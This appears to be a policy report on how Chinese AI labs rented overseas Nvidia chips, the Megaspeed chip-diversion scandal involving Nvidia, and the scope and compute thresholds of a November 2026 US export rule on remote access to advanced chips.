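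In July 2026, Z.ai also reportedly completed a one-gigawatt data centre in China that runs only on Chinese chips (Hsiao, 2026, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*). A gigawatt can power several hundred thousand AI chips. If the site were full of working chips, the overseas share of Z.ai's computing power could hardly be large, and it would be odd for the loss of some rented servers to delay its main model. Much of the site may still have been empty in November, or its Chinese chips may not yet be suitable for the final training of a 3-trillion-parameter model. In the second case, Z.ai could still need its overseas chips even if they were a small share of the total.

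Being on the Entity List made renting more important to Z.ai and probably harder to arrange. BIS added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

Z.ai's listing covers even ordinary items that other Chinese companies can buy freely. BIS usually refuses licences to supply listed companies, so its case-by-case review of H200 sales was unlikely to help Z.ai. Renting was therefore the company's most plausible lawful way to use Nvidia's newer chips.

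An older example of a listed company renting chips is iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that the US government put on the list in 2019. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that iFlytek rented access to Nvidia A100s it could not buy. ForkLog's *Media* relays their account that renting was costly but workable. The machines belonged to other companies and may well have been in China, where Nvidia could sell A100s until the controls of October 2022. The example therefore supports the idea that a listed company could rent chips, but it is little evidence of whether foreign providers would accept one as a customer.

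A foreign neocloud had good commercial reasons to turn Z.ai away even when the rental was lawful. If BIS acted on its May 2025 warning and added the neocloud to the Entity List, the neocloud could lose the Nvidia shipments it relies on. BIS gave a military reason for listing Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), so a provider could not easily claim that it had never considered a military use. A cautious provider might have charged Z.ai more, or refused it and accepted Moonshot.

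### DeepSeek

DeepSeek stated in its December 2024 technical report that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia designed for China after the 2022 controls. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on a cluster of that size. Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China until BIS rewrote the controls in October 2023.

The V3 report also gives the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training, which DeepSeek calculated by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used that price to value the machine time, which does not mean that it rented the machines or that they were abroad.

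In a March 2025 account of its systems, DeepSeek reported that inference for V3 and R1 had used an average of about 227 servers over one day, each with eight H800s, or roughly 1,800 chips in total. Together with the training cluster, that makes about 4,000 chips. Chinese companies could once buy H800s legally, so DeepSeek could have done all this without overseas capacity.

These are company documents about the specific models, but they are incomplete. DeepSeek noted that its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and it did not publish a full list of the chips it could use. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds. DeepSeek's figures also predate its V4 models of 2026, which may have needed much more.

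In June 2025, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was seeking access to data centres in Southeast Asia to use American chips remotely, and that it had tried to use shell companies in the region to evade export controls. The official declined to say whether the evasion had succeeded. The official also alleged that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

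Of these allegations, buying chips through a shell company to hide a Chinese parent would have been a violation, but seeking remote access was not one in itself. The allegation that DeepSeek sought access also does not show that it got any. There is no firm public evidence identifying a particular overseas data centre that DeepSeek rented, the chips in it or when any rental began.

Liang (2026), in *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute*, suggests that by June 2026 DeepSeek was hiring people to build more of its own infrastructure. This implies that DeepSeek rented some of its computing power, but the provider could just as well be a Chinese cloud company. 박 reports, without giving a source, that DeepSeek is training its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. If so, DeepSeek may rely little on overseas computing power for that model.

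DeepSeek has also been accused of using smuggled chips, which is different from renting them abroad. In December 2025, The Information reported that the company had built its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that had been dismantled overseas and brought into China. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it.

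Nvidia's answer is weak evidence, because a seller would not necessarily know what happened to its chips after delivery, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in the controls appearing to work. DeepSeek's silence does not confirm the allegation. If the report is true, the estimate of how much DeepSeek rented abroad should be lower, because a company with thousands of Nvidia chips in China has less need to rent them in Malaysia. The allegation therefore does not support the view that a rule on overseas data centres would hurt DeepSeek, although it would matter a great deal to an enforcement agency.

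### How much Chinese companies rented in all

Total Chinese remote access to foreign clouds is far larger than anything reported about these labs. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, with a forecast, made before the rule, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Moonshot's Indonesian contract is about 0.5% of the 2026 total. The large internet platforms probably account for much more. The Financial Times, as retold in techwormom.pages.dev's *chinese tech giants move ai training overseas to access nvidia chips*, cited unnamed people who said that Alibaba and ByteDance lease capacity from foreign-owned data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, and The Business Times mentions a New York Times report about chips in Johor operated on Alibaba's behalf. Tencent's president told investors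 on 18 November that US restrictions had made advanced computing harder to obtain and might disrupt the company's next model in the short term, according to 박, while Alibaba's chief executive expected some short-term effect. These companies also have far more money to spend than the labs. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) expects China's AI capital spending to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, nearly a thousand times the value of the Indonesian contract. No reliable figures divide the million H100s between the platforms and everyone else, so the labs' combined share is unknown.

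| Lab | Evidence | Sense of dependence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Unnamed sources: releases could take a year or longer without overseas capacity (The Business Times) | Replacement time; indirectly a large share, or necessity for training |
| Moonshot AI | Official statement: use of GB300s in Thailand, "likely" for training (ChinaTechNews) | Possibly necessity; no figure for share |
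| Moonshot AI | Unnamed sources: cancelled contract in Indonesia (The Information); press reports of inquiries in Europe (Hess) | None for current use; evidence of planned growth abroad |
| Moonshot AI | Another company's documents, which Moonshot disputes: B300s in Qingyang (Stan) | None, because the chips were in China |
| Z.ai | Company document: about 70 per cent of research spending on computing services (prospectus) | None specifically; location of the machines unknown |
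| Z.ai | One unnamed source: the restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 (The Business Times) | Replacement time, weakly; possibly necessity |
| DeepSeek | Company documents: H800s for V3 and R1 | None; these models did not require overseas chips |
| DeepSeek | Unnamed US official: sought remote access in Southeast Asia (Reuters) | None; an attempt, with no confirmed rental |
| DeepSeek | Press allegation of smuggled chips, which Nvidia doubts (China Money Network) | None; concerns chips inside China |

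## Megaspeed, Nvidia and the origin of the rule

Megaspeed International, a neocloud based in Singapore, reportedly served the large Chinese platforms. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 those suspicions became part of a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job. BIS issued its remote-access rule within days.

### The company and its orders

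Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023. According to a Bloomberg article in Free Malaysia Today (2026), the company won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

The fullest account of Megaspeed's business comes from internal records of 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the total at 13.3 billion US dollars (the headline is in Singapore dollars). A companion article, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), explains that the sum includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is not a revenue figure.

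Speedmatrix, the company's Malaysian subsidiary, placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The listed orders total 3,450 H100 servers and about 3,070 H200 servers. These would hold some 52,000 chips at eight per server, compared with perhaps 740 to 2,200 in Moonshot's cancelled Indonesian contract. Another order, from July 2025, was for 249 GB300 modules costing $804 million in total. The price of more than $3 million each suggests that the modules were whole racks of 72 chips, which would add nearly 18,000 chips. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres filled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some of the deals may have required.

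### The arrangement with Alibaba

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly in the records as a customer for computing services. Some entries look like ordinary rentals, such as monthly agreements of $14 million to $16 million in late 2024. At $2 an hour per chip, each would pay for about 10,000 H100s for the month.

The later entries are much larger. Two from March 2025 amend an agreement that runs until March 2028. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, and the other $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. By comparison, Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres $3.2 million for each GB300 module, or $3.8 million with the extra components. If the systems were similar, Alibaba's deposits were roughly enough to buy them outright.

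The number 2,248 also appears in both a $445 million agreement listed among Apex's deals and Speedmatrix's largest order for H200 servers. Speedmatrix may well have bought those servers to fill Alibaba's order, though the match could be a coincidence.

Speedmatrix also pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Malaysian corporate records listed the pledge as active on 11 November 2026. Culper Research, a short-seller that would profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, had alleged in May that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The Reuters records make that allegation more credible.

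In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough to power nearly 70,000 H100s with their servers and networking. The New York Times had reported that Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor were running on Alibaba's behalf. YTL Power, the Malaysian company whose site came under scrutiny, denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

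If Apex only rented, the arrangement was generally lawful before November 2026. But it resembles the hard case of a cluster built to order, because Apex apparently paid about the price of the hardware in advance and had a contract for three more years. If BIS regarded Apex as the real buyer, the sellers would have needed a licence under the headquarters test.

In Apex's favour, the deposits were refundable, and a pledge that takes effect only on default is ordinary protection for anyone who pays billions in advance. Neither gives Apex the machines while Speedmatrix keeps its side of the contract. (If Apex enforced the pledge and took the servers, that would arguably be an in-country transfer and would require a licence of its own.)

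The records do not identify the end users or show that Chinese companies used the chips remotely, so they are better evidence of financing and orders than of use. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about them. It has said elsewhere that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

### Servers inside China

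The second kind of allegation is that servers went to China, which would have been illegal without a US licence. The Megaspeed records don't show any hardware reaching China. The evidence for this allegation comes mostly from Chinese loan filings.

A New York Times investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), identified nearly 400 servers at three companies tied to Alice Huang and her family. The reporters reviewed hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank that describe servers pledged as collateral. The filings do not mention Nvidia, but they list serial numbers, which the reporters compared with records on the websites of the servers' manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte.

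Most of the servers held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwell chips. The servers ended up in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Two of the recipients were the data-centre operators Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng. A man who appears to be Alice Huang's husband chaired Wuhu Century Longteng until 2024. Many of the filings date from before President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China.

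Bloomberg had already found signs of Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Bloomberg identified the rack from its serial number. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server in the documents for another loan, which is weaker evidence because it relies on the borrower's description. The 28 Blackwell servers in the New York Times count may include some of the same equipment, so adding the two findings together could count it twice.

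Jensen Huang once claimed that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg traced this rack to Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

Borrowers have a reason to exaggerate their collateral, but invented serial numbers would probably not match a manufacturer's records for the right type of machine, although a borrower could copy a genuine number. On balance, the filings are good evidence that restricted servers reached China.

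The loan filings are much weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent the servers to China. Those servers came from Super Micro and Gigabyte, whereas the largest orders in Megaspeed's records went to Aivres. Megaspeed may have had other suppliers, and servers often pass through several distributors before they reach a user. But the recipients' ties to Megaspeed's founder and her family do not show how the servers got there. Four hundred servers would also be only about 6 per cent of the Hopper servers that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres. The true number in China may be higher, because servers not used as collateral would not appear in the filings.

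CNN and Time investigated different parts of the story. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported CNN's finding that restricted institutions in China had obtained Nvidia hardware. A university's purchase is evidence of who bought the chips last, but without shipping records it does not identify who brought them into the country.

Ganguly's (2026) Time article, *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traced a network of companies that connects Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Megaspeed's ownership could matter even if no server ever left Malaysia, because the headquarters test required a licence for every sale if its ultimate parent was in China when it bought the chips. A past investment that gave no Chinese company control would not trigger that requirement.

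Super Micro said it did no business with the companies linked to Alice Huang and her family. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. The New York Times could not reach Alice Huang, whose whereabouts are unknown. Jensen Huang told Congress on 1 December that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. His statement does not rule out diversion by a customer that Nvidia wrongly trusted.

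### Huang's resignation and the investigations

Jensen Huang resigned in the second week of November after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump intervened on his behalf. The relationship matters for export controls if it helped Megaspeed obtain chips or led Nvidia to check the company less carefully. Nvidia's four-day approval of Megaspeed could reflect favouritism or generally lax checks on new partners.

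The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang passed information to China's Ministry of State Security. Reuters could not verify her alleged government links, and China called the accusations groundless. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, but she may have kept some influence, since CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) described her as the controlling shareholder in November 2026.

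The US Commerce and Justice departments' investigation of Megaspeed predates the scandal. It began in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and in 2025 US and Singaporean officials interviewed Alice Huang. They also inspected Megaspeed's premises in June that year, as CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports. The departments do not usually comment on open investigations, but they made an exception in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

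The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", wording that does not allege a crime.

US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The following month, Speedmatrix ordered $804 million of GB300 hardware from Aivres, a server maker, so Megaspeed could still try to obtain new Nvidia chips after losing its direct supply. Nvidia now says that it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it. On 30 November, Nvidia also announced plans to hire a chief compliance officer and to require overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its chips.

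On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. In its notice, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS cited a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

The listing quickly affected Megaspeed's rental business. The next day DayOne Data Centers, a Singapore operator that hopes to sell shares in the United States, began telling lenders it would end an 18-megawatt lease with Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Eighteen megawatts could power roughly 13,000 H100s.

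Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning. Investigations there continue. In Malaysia, the trade ministry said on 13 November that it had not "cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It is working with the customs department to find out whether any chips that entered Malaysia left lawfully, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). In Washington, Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

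### Did the scandal produce the rule?

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also links the rule to the scandal. The timing is consistent with this link, since BIS issued the rule on 16 November, the week after Jensen Huang resigned.

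But the idea of controlling rental was much older than the scandal. BIS had asked for suggestions in 2023 and promised in 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act ten months before the scandal.

It is less certain whether officials had a draft ready. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which cites two people familiar with the process, mentions that the rule could help the department answer criticism. The article was therefore probably written after the scandal broke, and it does not establish how much work officials had done by then. Still, the finished rule has a computing threshold, exemptions, a list of countries and a transition period. Officials would have struggled to write and agree on all of that within a week, so they very likely had at least a partial draft.

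The scandal probably hastened the rule. BIS had left its promise unfulfilled for a year and a half, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters article. Then the Commerce Department came under intense pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling, and the rule appeared within days. Reuters described the department as "scrambling" to show that it was acting.

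President Trump's diplomacy may also explain the date. BIS issued the rule as he left for China, and it took effect on 19 November, the day of his planned meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or takes punitive measures on technology before such meetings. So the rule might have come out in mid-November even without Megaspeed, as a way to gain leverage.

The administration's earlier conduct makes this less convincing. Before Megaspeed, it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. It had also held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Given that caution, it might have been expected to delay the rule until after the meeting. Domestic pressure is a good explanation for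 why it did not, though Trump may also have welcomed the leverage.

The scandal may also have influenced who wrote the rule. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes both statements.

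Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and questioned whether Nvidia knew its client. The White House may have given the work to the Treasury because it had lost confidence in Commerce. But BIS did not disclose when the other agencies took over, and they could have done so before the scandal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also travelled to China with Trump, which Reuters took as a sign that he still had the president's support.

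There is little evidence that Megaspeed influenced the rule's terms. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Megaspeed had its headquarters or projects in the first four, but officials worried about Chinese use of Southeast Asian data centres could have chosen those countries without thinking of Megaspeed, and the company's reported projects do not explain the choice of Brazil. The rule also exempts certain systems that online retailers and social media companies use. That exemption would be strange in a rule designed around Megaspeed, because a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the world's biggest online retailers, made some of the largest deals in Megaspeed's records.

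## Which data centres and customers the November 2026 rule covers

The rule created two independent licence requirements. A data-centre licence, under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, is required for advanced chips for data centres that give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. A country licence is required for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them.

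### A licence for the chips, not the rental

Under section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre of this kind. BIS has restricted the supply of the chips and not their use, so nobody needs a licence to sign a rental contract or log in. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a fair description of its aim but not of how it works.

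Suppose a neocloud in Osaka orders 2,000 B200s from a server maker in Taiwan and plans to rent them to a Beijing lab. The server maker needs the licence because it ships the chips, and the lab has nothing to apply for.

Under this mechanism, data centres in the United States seem to be outside the control, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the covered data centres as "wherever located". Chips that arrive in Texas, for example, are an import, and an in-country transfer is by definition a change within a foreign country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, an analysis of the rule and its effects, that it is not illegal for Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

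The rule could also be expensive for operators because, as BIS describes it, a shipment of covered chips needs a licence if the data centre serves a Chinese company, even if the chips in that shipment will not. On a literal reading, if a site with 20,000 chips rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing lab, its suppliers need a licence for every later delivery of covered chips, including those for a Japanese bank in the next hall. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

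### Chips and customers

BIS calls the covered products "advanced SI items" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. According to Morrison Foerster, they include the advanced chips themselves, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Products that contain these chips are covered even if BIS classifies them mainly for another feature, such as encryption. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers attach to GPUs, is not covered when a company ships it separately. The H100, H200, B200 and B300 are all covered, even though BIS considers applications to sell the H200 to China itself.

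Export regulations often do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS has ruled out that exception here, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

BIS had applied a headquarters test to chip buyers since 2023, and the rule extends it to companies that rent chips. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, whatever its line of business. The rule therefore covers a Chinese carmaker that simulates crashes, as well as Chinese AI labs and Russian or Iranian companies. It also covers a subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai whose ultimate parent is in Germany.

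The control covers "direct or indirect" access, so it still applies if an operator rents to a reseller knowing that the reseller will pass the capacity on to a Beijing lab. It also covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. A contractor in Tokyo that trains a model for a Beijing lab is providing computing power for that lab, even if nobody in Beijing logs in.

The word "for" is harder to apply to open models. If a company downloads the published weights of Kimi K3 and sells the model's answers to its own customers, it probably isn't providing computing power for Moonshot, because Moonshot neither ordered the work nor controls it. If Moonshot paid the same company to serve Moonshot's users, the company would be providing computing power for Moonshot.

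BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the covered countries. These checks are broader than the headquarters test. For example, if a fund in Shenzhen owns a fifth of a Singapore start-up, the data centre operator has to find out about the fund and whether the start-up has a parent company, even though the fund's stake alone does not make the start-up a Chinese company.

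### What a supplier has to know

"Knowledge" again includes awareness that something is highly probable. A server maker that has seen an announcement of the Beijing lab's tenancy can't claim it didn't know. It has a much stronger case if it asked the right questions, received plausible answers and had no reason to doubt them, even if the operator lied.

Morrison Foerster points out that what matters is the supplier's knowledge at the time of the transaction. If an operator signs its first Chinese customer a year after delivery, and the supplier had no sign that this would happen, the supplier did not need a data-centre licence.

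The facts a supplier must know have changed more than the definition of knowledge has. BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies applied only if a party knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Under section 744.24, the supplier's relevant knowledge is who will use the data centre and how much computing power they will get. The purpose matters only for one exemption, and inference counts as well as training.

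### How to calculate aggregate TPP

Computing power is "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The export regulations calculate a chip's TPP as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic calculation in a neural network. Nvidia counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on its datasheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each number that the chip multiplies.

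Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 989 × 16, or 15,824. At eight bits the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the score is the same. Datasheets often also list a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. Under the regulations, the score is based on the lower "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping.

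To find aggregate TPP, one adds up the scores of all the relevant chips. The table uses Nvidia's published dense speeds.

| Chip | Speed used (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 222 |
| B300 in a 72-chip GB300 rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

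The B300 is scored on four-bit arithmetic because the regulations use a chip's highest score across bit lengths. Nvidia made it much faster than the B200 at four-bit arithmetic, but not at sixteen-bit, where its score in an eight-chip server would be 36,000, the same as the B200's. With the four-bit score, a B300 counts as about three and a half H100s for this purpose, although it does only a little more than twice as much sixteen-bit work as an H100.

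An operator normally rents out whole servers, so it can provide a covered customer with up to 94 H100 servers, 41 B200 servers, 27 B300 servers or two GB300 racks without exceeding the threshold. Moonshot's cancelled Indonesian contract, for an estimated 740 to 2,200 B300s, would have been three to ten times the threshold.

### What a lab could do below the threshold

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so the cluster had an aggregate TPP of about 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. The eight-week run would take about five months on 758 of these chips, assuming that the smaller cluster was equally efficient.

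A lab can therefore train a model like DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 without exceeding the threshold, if it can wait. The run would take longer on B300s, around seven and a half months, because DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic at eight bits, and at that precision 222 B300s are only about two-thirds as fast as 758 H100s. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, would take more than ten years on 758 H100s.

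BIS would have treated a larger quantity of chips as harmless under the AI Diffusion Rule, which had an exception for what Faegre Drinker (2025) calls low amounts of computing power. The limit was 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, which is more than twice the new threshold. The comparison is loose because the exception applied to chips delivered to a buyer, and BIS did not intend it for Chinese companies.

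The threshold is set in TPP, which measures speed, although BIS writes of a significant "volume" of computing power. How long the customer uses the chips therefore makes no difference. Renting 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, but renting 700 for five years does not, even though the longer rental provides hundreds of times as much computing.

### One customer or all of them?

The threshold applies to the computing power that covered customers can use, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 50,000 chips is below the threshold if its only Chinese customer rents 100 H100s. But eight unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together use 12.7 million TPP, though none of them would come close to the threshold alone.

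BIS's explanation of the rule supports both ways of counting. It refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a covered country when it introduces the licence requirement, but to "companies" when it discusses later changes of use and existing services. The law firms differ in the same way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses "an entity", while Morrison Foerster uses "companies".

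Counting each customer separately fits the rule's purpose better. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models, and eight start-ups with 100 chips each cannot combine them into one large training run unless they cooperate. It would also be strange if a ninth start-up's contract brought the first eight under the rule.

The argument for adding customers together is that it prevents a lab from splitting an order among friendly companies. Lawyers also commonly read "an entity" to include several entities, whereas "companies" is harder to read as meaning each company separately. The wording slightly favours a combined total, which is also safer for operators to use until BIS clarifies the point. Even if BIS counts customers separately, it would be unwise to treat two subsidiaries of the same Beijing parent as two customers.

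### Linked data centres

An operator may not be able to avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings, because the count also covers "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole.

Nearly all data centres are connected to the internet, so a connection alone is probably not enough. Large cloud companies, by contrast, routinely design groups of nearby data centres to do all three things, and their customers may not know which building they are using. Such a company would have to add up its Chinese customers' use across the whole group.

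### Later changes of use and the recommender exemption

A data centre that had no Chinese customers when its chips arrived needs a licence if it later starts to provide them with computing power above the threshold. The rule treats that change as a transfer, even though no chip moves. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase, for example because they bought the servers second-hand.

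An increase in an existing customer's computing power can trigger the licence requirement, just as a new customer can. If an operator replaces a Beijing lab's 700 H100s with 700 B200s, the lab's computing power rises from 11.1 million to 25.2 million TPP, and the delivery of the B200s would need a licence.

The data-centre licence does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, posts or videos to show each user. BIS mentions those used by online retailers and social media companies and believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems can need thousands of GPUs because they rank huge numbers of items for hundreds of millions of people.

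The exemption applies to a particular use of the chips, but the same chips can do other work. A retailer could run its recommendation system on 5,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on them at night, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs some way of knowing what the customer is running.

### Five cases

The data centres in these cases are in Japan and have Japanese owners, so that the country licence doesn't complicate them.

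For example, a Beijing lab's subsidiary in Singapore might want to rent 1,000 newly delivered H100s. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, so the supplier would need a licence if it knew of the plan. It would not need one for 750 chips, which have an aggregate TPP of 11.9 million. Selling the subsidiary even one chip would require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release that the rule aligns remote access with the controls on physical shipments, but the threshold leaves rental much less restricted than purchase.

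A Chinese lab might rent 500 H100s in each of two networked halls, which is 7.9 million TPP per hall. If one operator manages the halls as a single system, with shared resources, balanced workloads and replicated data, the rule counts their combined 15.8 million TPP, and new chips for either hall need a licence. If the halls share only an owner and an internet connection, the rule probably counts them separately.

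The case is harder if two unrelated operators each run a hall with 500 of the chips and the lab's own software divides one training run between them. The lab might be the only party that treats the two halls as one unit. Each operator would know about its own chips but might have no reason to suspect the rest, so it would be difficult to show that either had the required knowledge.

Whether a 500-chip rental exceeds the threshold depends on the chip model. Five hundred H100s total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but 500 B200s total 18 million and 500 B300s total 27 million. An operator whose contract promises "500 GPUs" without naming a model could exceed the threshold by substituting newer chips.

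If a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s to choose which products to show its customers, the exemption for recommender systems covers this use, although the chips have an aggregate TPP of 31.6 million. If the retailer also wants 700 H100s for a shopping chatbot, the chatbot is not obviously a recommender system, even if it recommends products. The 700 chips would stay below the threshold only if the exempt 2,000 do not count towards it. The natural reading is that they do not count, since BIS excluded that use from the licence requirement altogether.

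If a Japanese university's lease on 800 H100s installed in 2024 ends and the operator offers the chips to a Chinese lab, the operator needs a licence before the service begins. The chips would stay in the same racks, but the new use exceeds the threshold, at 12.7 million TPP. The operator cannot use the 90-day period for obtaining a licence, which is only for services that data centres were already providing before BIS published the rule.

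### The licence for five countries

Several of these answers would change if the data centres were in Johor, Malaysia, because the country licence applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It has no threshold, so a Malaysian neocloud's supplier needs a licence for a single H100 server, even if all the neocloud's customers are European.

BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for the country groups that BIS added to its chip controls in 2023, according to Morrison Foerster.

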